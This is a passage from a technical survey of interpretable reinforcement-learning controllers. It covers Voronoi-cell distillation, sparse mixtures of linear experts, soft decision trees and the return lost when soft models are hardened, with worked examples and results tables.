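The minimum distance in step 3 controls how fine the partition can be. In SimpleGoal, a point must cross a square to reach one corner while avoiding a pit in the middle. On this task, a minimum distance of 0.3 produced nine cells and 0.6 produced three.

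Ranking states by Q-value alone is flawed because a low value can mean either that the linear controller's action is poor or that no action would do well in that state. Suppose the teacher's action is worth 20 in one state and the linear controller's is worth 19, while in another state the values are 200 and 120. The algorithm gives priority to the first state, where copying the teacher perfectly would gain 1, over the second, where it would gain 80. Ranking by the difference between the two values would avoid this, and the critic can supply both. The filter is also loose, keeping the lowest 50 to 80 per cent of the states that pass the distance test, depending on the task.

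The same team's earlier algorithm, from *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025), works without the critic. It replays the teacher's episodes and averages the linear controller's squared action error from the moment the path enters a cell. When this average passes a threshold and the current state is far enough from the codeword, that state becomes a new codeword. The algorithm also merges neighbouring cells whose controllers have similar parameters. It uses Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences along each axis, while the 2026 version uses straight-line distance.

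The 2025 experiments covered only two tasks, both with two-dimensional states. On MountainCar with a continuous force, the students averaged 93.5, the same as their teacher. On SimpleGoal they averaged 12.7 against the teacher's 16.6, partly because some of them steered into the pit. Deproost and colleagues' example policies have 32 cells for MountainCar and 13 for SimpleGoal. The critic-driven version uses fewer, averaging 5.8 for MountainCar and 3.6 for SimpleGoal.

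### How much of the teacher's return the cells keep

The 2026 experiments distilled each teacher 20 times. They also tested a variant that places new codewords at random.

| Task | TD3 teacher | Return, critic-driven | Controllers | Return, random placement | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
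| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

On LunarLander, about 56 linear controllers keep 96 per cent of the teacher's return, but the teacher is weak. Ringer and Tokic's single tree scored 236 on the same version of the task, which is higher than the teacher's score. The Voronoi experiments don't include an ordinary tree distilled from the same TD3 policy, so they can't show how much of the return lost by such a tree the Voronoi cells recover.

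BipedalWalker is much harder. A two-legged robot with a 24-number state must walk by setting four joint torques, and the students' return is 87 points, or 28 per cent, below the teacher's. The students are also not especially small, since each controller has 4 × 25 = 100 parameters and 117 controllers have 11,700.

Part of the loss may come from the training data, since the algorithm is a form of behaviour cloning. A DAgger loop might therefore help more than additional cells. The distance measure may also contribute. Deproost and colleagues had already warned that "nearest" becomes less meaningful as the number of dimensions grows, because two states can agree on almost every variable and still differ on the one that matters.

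On BipedalWalker, random placement with about 364 controllers scored 31 points lower than critic-driven placement with 117. This difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. On LunarLander, random placement scored 6 points higher, but this difference is about one standard error. The experiment doesn't isolate the critic's contribution, because random placement also skips the clustering step. It also doesn't test random placement with the same number of controllers. With 364, each controller has less data to learn from, which alone could lower the return.

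### A three-region controller for MountainCar

With a larger minimum distance, the critic-driven method produced a MountainCar policy with only three cells. The state is the car's position x, from −1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity v, from −0.07 to 0.07. The action is a force from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The goal is at x = 0.45 on the right-hand hill, which the car can climb only after backing up the left-hand one.

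| Codeword (x, v) | Approximate cell | Force |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.880, 0.002) | Left slope, x below −0.73 | −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660 |
| (−0.573, 0.000) | Valley floor, x from −0.73 to −0.37 | −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567 |
| (−0.175, 0.044) | Right slope, x above −0.37 | 1.000 |

If the car starts at rest at x = −0.5, the valley formula gives 0.92 + 0 − 1.57 = −0.64, so the car moves left. As it picks up speed, the large weight on velocity strengthens the push. At x = −0.6 and v = −0.02, the formula gives −1.26, and the task limits this to −1.

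On the left slope, position matters more. At x = −0.85 and v = −0.01, the force is 7.63 − 0.30 − 6.66 = +0.67, so the controller pushes right while the car is still rolling slowly left.

The car then returns to the valley with a positive velocity. At x = −0.6 and v = 0.03, the valley formula gives +0.74, a force to the right instead of the left as at the start, because the velocity has changed sign. Once the car passes x = −0.37, it accelerates at full force until it reaches the goal.

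The policy consists of 15 numbers, two for each codeword and three for each controller. The borders between its cells are almost vertical in a plot of velocity against position, so a tree with two tests on position and a linear formula in each leaf would be nearly the same policy.

The borders are nearly vertical because of the units. Position varies over a range of 1.8 and velocity over only 0.14, so position dominates the distance between two states. Expressing velocity in smaller units would make its numbers larger and could tilt the borders, even though the car would be the same. An engineer using Voronoi cells therefore has to choose the scale of each variable carefully.

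### Learning the regions and controllers together

SMoSE (sparse mixture of shallow experts) divides the state space with a router, a hard linear gate like that of MoËT_h, rather than by distance. The policy in *SMOSE* has eight linear experts.

The published formulas omit constant terms, but the published parameter counts fit only if the formulas include them. Without constants, every border would pass through the origin, and doubling every state variable would never change which expert acts. Hopper, a one-legged robot, has 11 state variables and three torques, and the paper counts 168 active parameters: 8 × 12 = 96 for the router and 2 × 3 × 12 = 72 for one expert, where 12 is the 11 state variables plus a constant. The factor of two arises because each expert also learns how much random exploration to add to each torque during training.

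SMoSE has no teacher. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the router and experts together on reward for a million steps. SAC uses a neural critic during training, but the finished controller doesn't need one.

Choosing a single expert at each step can cause training to collapse. An expert that acts often at first receives more training, improves and wins still more states, until the others hardly act at all. SMoSE adds two penalties to prevent this. One applies to the total router weight that each expert receives over a batch of states, and the other to the number of states each expert is likely to win when the router's scores include some random noise. Both have the form

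½ (standard deviation ÷ mean)²,

calculated across the experts. If two experts have totals of 90 and 10, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 40 and the penalty is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. With equal totals, the penalty is zero.

The evaluation uses six tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Four involve walking, hopping or running robots, Reacher is a two-joint arm that must touch a target, and Swimmer is a chain of three links in a fluid. The comparison includes neural controllers of three sizes, all trained with SAC. The large network has at least about 70,000 parameters. The medium one has about as many as SMoSE has in total (1,872 on Walker2d), and the small one about as many as SMoSE uses at each step (360). Returns are averaged over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes each.

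| Task | Large network | Medium network | Small network | SMoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,358 | 4,021 | 2,967 | 4,224 |
| Hopper | 2,636 | 3,224 | 3,076 | 2,816 |
| Ant | 5,255 | 4,894 | 4,163 | 3,245 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,810 | 8,992 | 7,214 | 7,310 |
| Reacher | −3.75 | −4.02 | −4.82 | −5.49 |
| Swimmer | 68.6 | 71.9 | 59.4 | 45.4 |

SMoSE does best on Walker2d, where its eight linear controllers earn 97 per cent of the large network's return and beat the medium and small networks. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it earns only 62 per cent of the large network's return. The small network also beats SMoSE on four of the six tasks, so the simple structure usually lowers the return even compared with an equally small neural controller.

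More experts help on some tasks. *SMOSE* reports that going from 8 to 32 experts raised the return on Hopper from 2,816 to 3,329, higher than the returns of all three networks. On HalfCheetah, the return rose from 7,310 to 7,925 with 16 experts but only to 7,970 with 32, about a third below the large network's return.

On Swimmer, the return stayed between 44 and 47 for every number of experts from 3 to 32. This is weak evidence against linear experts, because the training algorithm is probably part of the problem. All the SAC networks did poorly too, while a network trained with PPO scored 93 and programs evolved by genetic programming scored about 280.

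SMoSE also gets much higher returns than Ringer and Tokic's single trees, which scored 1,815 on Walker2d and 5,023 on HalfCheetah. This suggests that linear experts can recover much of the return that constant leaves lose on running robots. But the trees imitated a teacher, while SMoSE trained on reward, so the difference can't be attributed to the model alone. The SMoSE experiments also don't compare it with a single linear controller, so they don't show how much the regions add. This matters because a single linear policy can do well on some MuJoCo tasks.

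### Constant actions around typical states

*SMOSE* also reports much higher returns than the earlier mixture by Akrour and colleagues, for example 4,224 against 775 on Walker2d. This comparison isn't sound, because the earlier results come from PyBullet, a different simulator with heavier robots, and Akrour and colleagues say that the MuJoCo versions are generally easier. The comparison also lists exactly the same return and spread for the earlier mixture on HalfCheetah and Ant, which is probably a copying error.

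The two models also differ in design. Each expert in the earlier mixture is a constant action aᵢ attached to a prototype pᵢ, a state that the robot visited during training. The gate is soft. An expert's influence falls with the squared distance from its prototype,

wᵢ(s) = mᵢ exp(−τ‖s − pᵢ‖²),

where mᵢ is a learned weight and τ controls how quickly the influence fades. The average action is

Σᵢ wᵢ(s) aᵢ ÷ (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ(s)).

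The 1 in the denominator represents a default action of zero. Far from every prototype, all the wᵢ are close to zero, so the command approaches zero. Near the prototypes, the command changes smoothly from one constant to another, so the model can produce a ramp without linear experts.

The mixture is again trained directly on reward. With its largest number of prototypes (20 or 40, depending on the task), it outperformed PPO networks on five of seven tasks and networks trained with TRPO, a related algorithm, on two. With small numbers of prototypes, it did worse than both kinds of network on every task. It learned to make the four-legged Ant walk with 10 prototypes and 378 parameters, compared with 6,544 parameters for the neural controllers. On PyBullet's Walker2D, it kept the robot steady but never learned to make it walk, even with 40 prototypes.

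A finished policy may use fewer experts than training requires. The hopping gait relied on only three of its ten prototypes, but when Akrour and colleagues started training with so few, the robot at best stayed upright. The spare experts seem to help the search for a policy.

### The nearest codeword as a linear score

Voronoi cells and linear gates look like different ways to divide the state space, but with straight-line distance, the cells are a special case of the gate. The squared distance from a state s to a codeword cᵢ is

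‖s − cᵢ‖² = ‖s‖² − 2cᵢ·s + ‖cᵢ‖².

The term ‖s‖² is the same for every codeword, so it can't affect which one is nearest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 shows that the nearest codeword is the one with the highest value of

cᵢ·s − ½‖cᵢ‖².

This is a linear score with weights cᵢ and constant −½‖cᵢ‖². In the MountainCar policy, a car at rest at x = −0.5 gives scores of 0.053 for the left-slope codeword, 0.122 for the valley and 0.071 for the right slope. The valley codeword scores highest because it is closest to the car's state.

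A Voronoi student therefore has a hard linear gate whose constants depend on its weights. An engineer could convert this gate to the form used in MoËT_h without changing any of the student's actions, then adjust the weights and constants independently to improve the fit.

That freedom allows partitions that Voronoi cells cannot produce. Suppose the state is a single number, and the best partition has a cell 10 units wide between two cells that are each 1 unit wide. A Voronoi border always lies halfway between the codewords on either side. Each narrow cell's codeword is within 1 unit of its border with the wide cell, so the wide cell's codeword would have to be within 1 unit of both borders, which is impossible because they are 10 units apart. A linear gate can represent this partition with one expert per cell, while a Voronoi student would need several codewords with identical controllers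 to cover the wide cell.

The same algebra applies to Akrour and colleagues' soft gate. If the default action is left out and the weights mᵢ are positive, each expert's share is a softmax of the linear scores

2τpᵢ·s − τ‖pᵢ‖² + log mᵢ.

MoËT's soft gate has this form. The default action breaks the equivalence because its influence is fixed at 1, so the ‖s‖² term no longer cancels.

The 2025 Voronoi algorithm uses Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences, so the borders between its cells can bend. For codewords at (0, 0) and (4, 2), the border is the diagonal line x + y = 3 between y = 0 and y = 2, the vertical line x = 1 above y = 2, and the vertical line x = 3 below y = 0. No single linear inequality describes this shape. If the codewords are at (0, 0) and (2, 2), every point with x below 0 and y above 2 is equally far from both, so the controller also needs a rule for breaking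 ties across a whole region. A verifier must consider separate cases for the bends, whereas with straight-line distance each cell in a partition of k cells needs at most k − 1 linear inequalities.

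## Soft decision trees

A soft decision tree, also called a differentiable decision tree, avoids the jumps of a hard gate because each test gives a graded result. Researchers fix the tree's size in advance, and its tests are oblique.

### How a soft tree chooses an action

Each inner node i has a weight vector wᵢ and a constant bᵢ. It sends state s to the right with probability

pᵢ(s) = σ(α(wᵢ·s + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

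and to the left with probability 1 − pᵢ(s). The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero, nearly 1 for large positive numbers and nearly 0 for large negative ones. The steepness α controls how sharply the answer changes near the boundary.

A leaf's weight Pℓ(s) is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the weights of all the leaves add up to one. Each leaf stores fixed action probabilities Qℓ(a), which the tree blends:

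π(a | s) = Σℓ Pℓ(s) Qℓ(a).

A hypothetical tree of depth 2 with a steepness of 1 receives the state s = (0.5, −1). The root computes 2s₁ + s₂ + 0.5 = 0.5 and goes right with probability 0.622. The left node computes s₁ − s₂ − 0.5 = 1 and goes right with probability 0.731. The right node computes −2s₁ + s₂ + 1 = −1 and goes right with probability 0.269.

| Path to the leaf | Leaf's probability of "push right" | Leaf's weight, α = 1 | Leaf's weight, α = 5 |
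|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.8 | 0.378 × 0.269 = 0.102 | 0.001 |
| Left, right | 0.9 | 0.378 × 0.731 = 0.276 | 0.075 |
| Right, left | 0.1 | 0.622 × 0.731 = 0.455 | 0.918 |
| Right, right | 0.9 | 0.622 × 0.269 = 0.167 | 0.006 |

With α = 1, the blended probability of "push right" is 0.53, so the tree pushes right even though the leaf with the largest weight assigns a high probability to "push left". Raising α to 5 while keeping the same tests and leaves lowers the blended probability to 0.17, so the tree pushes left.

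### Steepness and the gradient

As α grows, each test approaches a yes/no answer and the soft tree approaches a hard oblique tree. The tests give graded answers because gradient descent needs them. At a node with weighted sum z, the answer changes with z at a rate of αp(1 − p). For z = 0.5, the rate is 0.24 when α = 1 but about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ when α = 100. A very steep tree therefore learns almost nothing from states that are not close to a boundary. If α is close to zero, every test outputs about 0.5 and the tree's output hardly depends on the state.

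Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, measured both effects on an artificial classification problem with two inputs and four classes. Their soft tree, which has 63 tests, was 47 per cent accurate with α = 0.01, 90 per cent with α = 1 and 78 per cent with α = 100. Raising α gradually from 1 to 100 during training gave 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent for a neural network with about as many parameters.

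Even when α is fixed, training can sharpen the tests unless something keeps the weights small, because doubling every weight and constant has the same effect as doubling α.

### Why no single path explains the action

In a soft tree, the leaves are the experts and the path probabilities are the gate's weights. Because the gate works in stages, the model is a hierarchical mixture of experts, a design from 1994. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) makes this connection and jokingly calls the leaves "bigots" because each returns the same distribution for every input.

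A hard oblique tree can have the same tests and leaves as a soft tree, but only one path determines its action. At depth 5, the hard tree evaluates 5 tests and uses one leaf, while the soft tree evaluates all 31 tests and blends all 32 leaves. Fully explaining one of the soft tree's actions therefore requires including every test and leaf.

A flat mixture such as MoËT with a soft gate also consults every expert, but its gate has a simpler geometry. The logarithm of the ratio between any two experts' weights is a linear function of the state. In a soft tree this holds only for two leaves that share a parent. For the outermost leaves of the depth-2 tree, with z₀ as the root's weighted sum and z₁ and z₂ as those of its left and right children, the logarithm of the ratio is

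αz₀ + log(1 + exp(αz₁)) − log(1 + exp(−αz₂)),

which is generally not linear. A verifier that can handle only linear constraints can therefore compare the gate scores in MoËT exactly but must approximate the weights in a soft tree.

Frosst and Hinton avoid blending by taking the output of the leaf with the highest weight. The explanation is then the list of tests on that leaf's path, and they found that this reduces accuracy only slightly. The path may still include a less likely branch. Suppose the root gives 0.55 of the weight to the right branch and 0.45 to the left, the right node splits its share evenly between two leaves, and the left node sends 95 per cent of its share to one leaf. That leaf has a weight of 0.43 and the two right-hand leaves have 0.275 each, so the chosen path goes left at the root even though the right branch has more weight.

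Each test can also use every state variable. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a training penalty that concentrates each test's weights on a few variables.

### Distilling a network into a soft tree

Frosst and Hinton train all the tests and leaves together by gradient descent, whereas ordinary tree-fitting algorithms choose one split at a time. Their loss compares each leaf separately with the teacher's output probabilities T(a):

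L(s) = −Σℓ Pℓ(s) Σₐ T(a) log Qℓ(a).

(The published formula has another logarithm on the outside, which would have to act on a negative number. The version here follows the description in words.)

Blending leaves doesn't lower this loss. If the teacher gives two actions equal probability, and one leaf gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while another gives 0.1 and 0.9, an equal blend matches the teacher exactly. The loss is still 1.20 for any combination of the two leaves. When one leaf is closer to the teacher than the others, the loss is lowest if that leaf has all the weight. Training therefore tends to sharpen the tests, which suits a model whose output will come from its best leaf alone.

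Training can get stuck when a node sends almost all inputs to one side, because its gradient is then close to zero. To prevent this, Frosst and Hinton add a penalty for uneven splits. If a node sends an average share r of its inputs to the right, its penalty is proportional to −½ log r − ½ log(1 − r), which is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 when r is 0.99. They halve the penalty at each level down the tree, because an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom.

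In classification experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 was 94.5 per cent accurate when it learned from the correct labels alone. Adding the teacher's probabilities to the labels raised this to 96.8 per cent, about halfway to the teacher's 99.2. On a data set of capital letters, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78 to 81 per cent, still well below the 95.9 per cent reached by the teacher, a group of networks.

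In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees* (2019), Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues applied the method to a policy that plays a Mario video game. The input is a 10-by-10 grid of integers, each standing for a type of object. Each test in the tree has one weight per cell, so the researchers could display it as a heat map. According to the reading notes in *Weekly Readings #14* (2020), the tree performed significantly worse than the network, and making it deeper helped only slightly.

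According to the same notes, the grid's numeric codes are a problem because they put the object types in an arbitrary order, with empty space as 0 and ground as 11. A linear test multiplies the code by a weight, so ground affects the result eleven times as strongly as an object with code 1. A network's hidden layers can undo this, but a tree that applies linear tests to the raw grid cannot easily do so. Part of the loss on Mario may come from this encoding.

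In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) found that soft trees trained to imitate the same kind of policy differed noticeably between runs, both in structure and in which variables mattered most. Two such trees might earn similar returns, but they would lead an engineer to different explanations of the teacher.

Ding and colleagues propose a more compact design, the cascading decision tree. A first tree computes a few intermediate features, each a weighted sum of the state variables, and a second tree tests only those features. With 8 state variables, 15 ordinary oblique tests need 120 weights. If two shared features are enough, the tests need 30 weights and the features 16, or 46 in total. The idea came from a hand-written LunarLander controller that computes two intermediate variables, one for correcting the craft's angle and one for hovering, and uses them to choose an engine.

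### Soft and hard trees from the same teacher

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* has the most direct test of the effect of softness, which *CDT* and the Mario experiments don't isolate. It distilled soft and hard trees of depth 2 to 9 from the same deep Q-network on CartPole. The teacher scored the maximum of 200 in each of 100 test episodes. Both kinds of tree learned from 148,452 recorded states and actions, the soft trees by Frosst and Hinton's method and the hard trees by a standard algorithm for axis-aligned trees.

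Every hard tree except the one of depth 3 scored 200. Soft trees of depths 2 to 5 and 7 also matched the teacher within the margin of error, but those of depths 6, 8 and 9 scored lower. The smallest soft tree to average 200 had 52 parameters, while the smallest hard tree had 6.

CartPole can test whether a soft tree can copy a good controller, but not whether softness recovers lost return, because the hard trees had lost none. The failures of the deeper soft trees are more informative. A deep soft tree can reproduce a shallow one by giving the extra leaves identical contents, so the deeper trees could represent a controller that scores 200, but training didn't find it.

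In the same experiments on MountainCar, hard trees did slightly better than soft trees. The teacher averaged −154, a weak score for this task. The soft tree of depth 5 came within the margin of error of the teacher's score, while the other soft trees mostly did worse. Hard trees of depth 7 or more matched the teacher or slightly beat it. But the depth-5 soft tree was smaller, with 190 parameters compared with at least 330 for those hard trees and 1,419 for the teacher network.

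On a car-racing task with images of 96 by 96 pixels, the soft trees never completed the track, while hard trees of depth 16 or more matched the teacher on each of three single tracks. Overfitting is a likely explanation for the soft trees' failure. A soft test on these images has 9,216 weights and a constant, so a tree of depth 5 would have about 286,000 parameters in its tests, but the training sets for single tracks contained only 2,310 to 3,320 frames. The hard trees could have done well by memorising the route, because the car was tested on the same track where the teacher had been recorded and always started from the same point.

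All these trees learned only from the teacher's own episodes, so a DAgger loop might have improved the soft ones.

### Training soft trees on reward

Because a soft tree is differentiable, it can also replace the neural policy in an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) trained soft trees this way, using PPO and no teacher, in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*.

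They first compared two ways to train the tree. In Q-learning, the leaves hold estimates of each action's value. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the leaves hold action probabilities, and training adjusts these directly to increase the return. The comparison used a chain of four states in which the best policy moves right in states 1 and 2 and left in states 3 and 4, so the best threshold is 2.5. With everything else set to sensible values, the Q-learning update was zero at five thresholds, only one of which was the best. The policy-gradient update was zero only at 2.465. The example is tiny, but it shows that Q-learning can stall at a bad threshold, which is a reason to prefer PPO.

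Silva and colleagues then trained soft trees with 2 to 32 leaves and networks with up to 32 hidden layers, and reported the best of each. On CartPole, both reached the maximum score of 500. On LunarLander, the soft tree scored 98 and the network 88. In a simulation where two drones track wildfires, the soft tree scored −32 and the network −87. In a small StarCraft II battle, both scored 6.6.

The tree compares well with the network on LunarLander only because the network scored less than half of the 200 needed to solve the task. When *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) repeated the comparison with PPO and tuned settings for both models, the network scored 241 and the soft tree −124. The table also includes hard trees of depth 8 distilled from the network. Every figure is an average over five training runs with five test episodes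 each.

| Task | Network | Soft tree, trained on reward | Hard tree, distilled | Share of the gap closed by the soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 | Gap too small |
| Acrobot | −72 | −77 | −75 | Gap too small |
| LunarLander | 241 | −124 | −150 | 7% |
| MountainCar, continuous force | 95 | −4 | 96 | No gap |
| Pendulum, continuous torque | −191 | −310 | −854 | 82% |

The best result for soft trees is on Pendulum, where the hard tree lost a great deal of return and the soft tree recovered most of it. But the soft tree had no teacher, so this isn't evidence about distillation.

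The poor results on LunarLander and MountainCar look like failures of training. Engelhardt and colleagues solved LunarLander with a hard oblique tree of depth 2, and a sufficiently steep soft tree can behave almost exactly like any hard oblique tree. On MountainCar, a score of −4 is roughly what a car gets if it uses little force and never reaches the goal, while even a hard tree of depth 5 scored 97 after learning from the network. Good soft trees must therefore exist for both tasks. A teacher might help find them, particularly on MountainCar, where a learner gets no positive reward until it reaches the top of the hill.

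The soft trees did better on five grid worlds. Their scores were within 0.01 of the network's on three, lower on the fourth (0.84 against 0.95), and higher on the fifth (0.95 against 0.76).

### A heat pump and a bridge

Most soft trees are full, meaning every branch has the same depth, so each added level doubles the number of leaves. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) grow the tree only where its output differs from its teacher's. The teacher is a deep Q-network that controls the heating in a simulated house. Its inputs are the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature, and its output is one of five power levels. Its reward penalises discomfort and the cost of electricity.

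1. The algorithm trains a single soft test with two leaves to match the teacher's preferences among the five actions.
2. It divides the training states between the leaves according to that test.
3. It finds the leaf that differs most from the teacher, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. It replaces that leaf with a new test, which it trains only on the states that reach it. The earlier tests stay fixed.
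5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the tree has the desired number of tests.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues built trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests from two months of data, ran them on 14 other days and presented the daily rewards as box plots. With enough tests, the asymmetric trees earned average rewards closer to the teacher's than full trees of the same size did, and they needed fewer tests to approach the teacher's level. Fixing the upper tests also made training more stable, because a change near the top of a full tree can disrupt everything below it. But the algorithm can't go back and improve an early test, and being able to do so is one of the main attractions of training a soft tree as a whole.

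After training, the method keeps only the variable with the largest weight in each test, so the finished controller is a hard axis-aligned tree. The algorithm therefore resembles ordinary tree fitting, with gradient descent in place of a search over thresholds. The results support growing trees unevenly. They don't show that soft tests were necessary, because the study doesn't include the obvious comparison with a standard tree of 31 tests.

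Moayyedi and Yang apply a soft tree to steel bridge maintenance. The state is the proportions of a bridge's girders in good, fair, poor and severe condition. Each year the policy chooses among no action, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement. PPO trains the tree directly on the cost of the work and the risk of failure.

Over 1,000 test episodes, the soft tree had an average cost of 1,577, compared with 1,541 for a neural policy. The 2.4 per cent difference is a little more than one standard error, so it could be due to chance. The tree had about twice as many parameters as the network (9,216 against 4,745). Pruning later reduced it to one oblique test with only a slightly higher cost. The task therefore needed very little of the tree's capacity, and the similar results are weak evidence of how soft trees would compare with networks on harder tasks.

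### Continuous commands

Both of those controllers choose from five actions. Soft trees have a more distinctive advantage when the command is continuous, because blending constant leaves produces a smooth ramp. Suppose a tree has one test, on a pole's tilt θ, and its two leaves hold the commands −2 and +2. Its output is

2σ(αθ) − 2(1 − σ(αθ)) = 2 tanh(αθ ÷ 2).

With α = 1.1, the soft controller's output stays within 0.04 of the straight line a = θ for every tilt from −1 to 1. A hard tree needs 20 constant leaves for similar accuracy. But the soft controller never outputs either of the commands stored in its leaves, −2 and +2, so reading the leaves would badly mislead an engineer. A hard version of the same tree would output only those two commands.

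Some recent work on continuous control uses soft tests only to obtain a gradient. *SPLIT-PO*, a bachelor's thesis by Hellouin de Menibus (2025), trains a tree with a linear formula in each leaf. The tree follows a single path when it acts, but the training algorithm computes the gradient as if the tests were soft. Each test also has a learned switch that can turn it off, which left some finished trees with only one to three leaves. On LunarLander with continuous engine power, the trees' returns ranged from 130 to 285, compared with 287 for a network. On a simple pendulum-balancing task, the tree matched the network's return of 1,000.

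The linear leaves provide the smooth commands in this design, so we can't infer from its success how well blended constants would do. The clearest evidence that blended constants can help comes from Pendulum, which needs only one torque, whereas the running robots on which Ringer and Tokic's trees lost about half of their teachers' return need six coordinated torques at every step.

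## What is lost when a soft model is made hard

People usually harden a soft model before reading or verifying it, by replacing each graded test with a yes/no test so that a single path determines the action. A person then has one list of conditions to follow, and an SMT solver can check comparisons between weighted sums instead of products of sigmoids. But the hardened model is not the policy that training optimised, and its reward can be far lower.

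Hardening also assumes that the blend was only a training aid. This is reasonable in a control task where the policy sees the whole state, because there is always an optimal policy that never randomises. It is not reasonable in poker. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) distils a poker solver into a tree whose leaves each specify one action, and the tree by design spreads probability over several leaves. Hardening this policy would make it easy to beat, because a player who always took the most probable action would give away information about their cards.

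### A smooth command becomes a switch

The one-test soft controller that turned a pole's tilt into a smooth command also shows what hardening does. If its leaves hold −1 and +1 and its test uses a state variable x, its output is

tanh(αx ÷ 2).

The hardened controller outputs −1 when x is negative and +1 when it is positive. With α = 2, the soft controller outputs 0.995 at x = 3, close to the hard controller's 1. At x = 0.1, the soft controller outputs 0.10, while the hard one still outputs 1.

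Suppose the controller has to bring x to zero, and each step subtracts half the command from x. Starting from 0.1, the soft controller moves x to 0.05, then 0.025, and keeps approaching zero. The hard controller moves x to −0.4, then back to 0.1, and repeats this cycle forever.

A steeper gate narrows the region where the soft and hard versions disagree. Their outputs differ by more than 0.1 only when x is within 2.94 ÷ α of zero, which is 1.47 for α = 2 and 0.03 for α = 100. But right beside zero the difference is still almost 1, and a good controller keeps x near zero most of the time.

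Making the soft tests steeper doesn't improve the hard policy either. In this example, the soft controller also starts to oscillate once α passes 8, so the two versions agree because both oscillate. A hard controller needs a different tree, such as one with an extra test and a leaf that outputs 0 whenever x is within 0.25 of zero. Training is more likely to find such a tree if the tests are nearly hard while the rest of the tree can still be adjusted, and several of the remedies below rely on this.

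With discrete actions, hardening matters only where it changes which action has the highest probability. For example, the depth-2 tree from the discussion of soft trees pushes right when α = 1, but its hardened version follows a single path to a leaf that pushes left.

### Converting to an ordinary tree

Many researchers want the final tree to be axis-aligned, so they simplify the tests as well as sharpening them. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. Each test keeps only the variable with the largest weight, the steepness becomes infinite, and each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

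Dropping variables can change a test's result at any steepness. For the state (0.2, 3), the left side of the test 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0 is 2.4, so the state passes, but it fails the simplified test 2x₁ − 1 > 0, where the left side is −0.6. Which variable is kept also depends on the units. If x₂ were expressed in units ten times larger, its weight would rise from 1 to 10, and simplification would keep x₂ instead of x₁.

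*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* measured the loss from this conversion. The table also shows SYMPOL, the paper's own method, which trains a hard tree from the start. LavaGap is a grid world in which the agent must get past a strip of lava.

| Task | Soft tree | Same tree after conversion | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 |
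| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| MountainCar, continuous force | −4 | −10 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |
| DoorKey | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| LavaGap (larger grid) | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

On CartPole, a perfect controller lost three-quarters of its return when it was made hard. On Pendulum, the converted tree did worse than every other policy in the comparison. The LunarLander and MountainCar results are less informative because the soft trees had already failed there.

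The paper also reports the loss as Cohen's d, which here is the difference between the average returns of the trained model and the finished policy, divided by their typical spread. Values above 0.8 count as large. Converted soft trees scored 3.1, and hard trees distilled from a network scored 3.4 at depth 5 and 2.5 at depth 8. Soft trees that were not converted scored 0.04, and SYMPOL scored −0.02.

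A small loss can produce a large d when returns hardly vary, because d depends on their spread. It also measures only the loss from conversion, not how well the hard model performs. For example, SYMPOL loses nothing in conversion on LunarLander, but its return of −57 is 298 points below the network's.

The experiment changes the variables, the steepness and the leaves together, so it can't show how much harm the sharper tests do alone. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison on eight classification data sets. The comparison uses adaptive neural trees, whose tests are small neural networks, and the hardened version keeps those networks.

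On a data set of satellite images, hardening lowered the average accuracy over ten runs from 88.2 to 83.7 per cent and raised the standard deviation from 0.6 to 13.5 points. We would expect these figures if one of the ten trees lost much of its accuracy and the other nine barely changed. On two other data sets, hardening made no difference to the average. An engineer therefore can't rely on the average drop in accuracy and has to test the tree they will deploy.

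### Choosing one program from a blend

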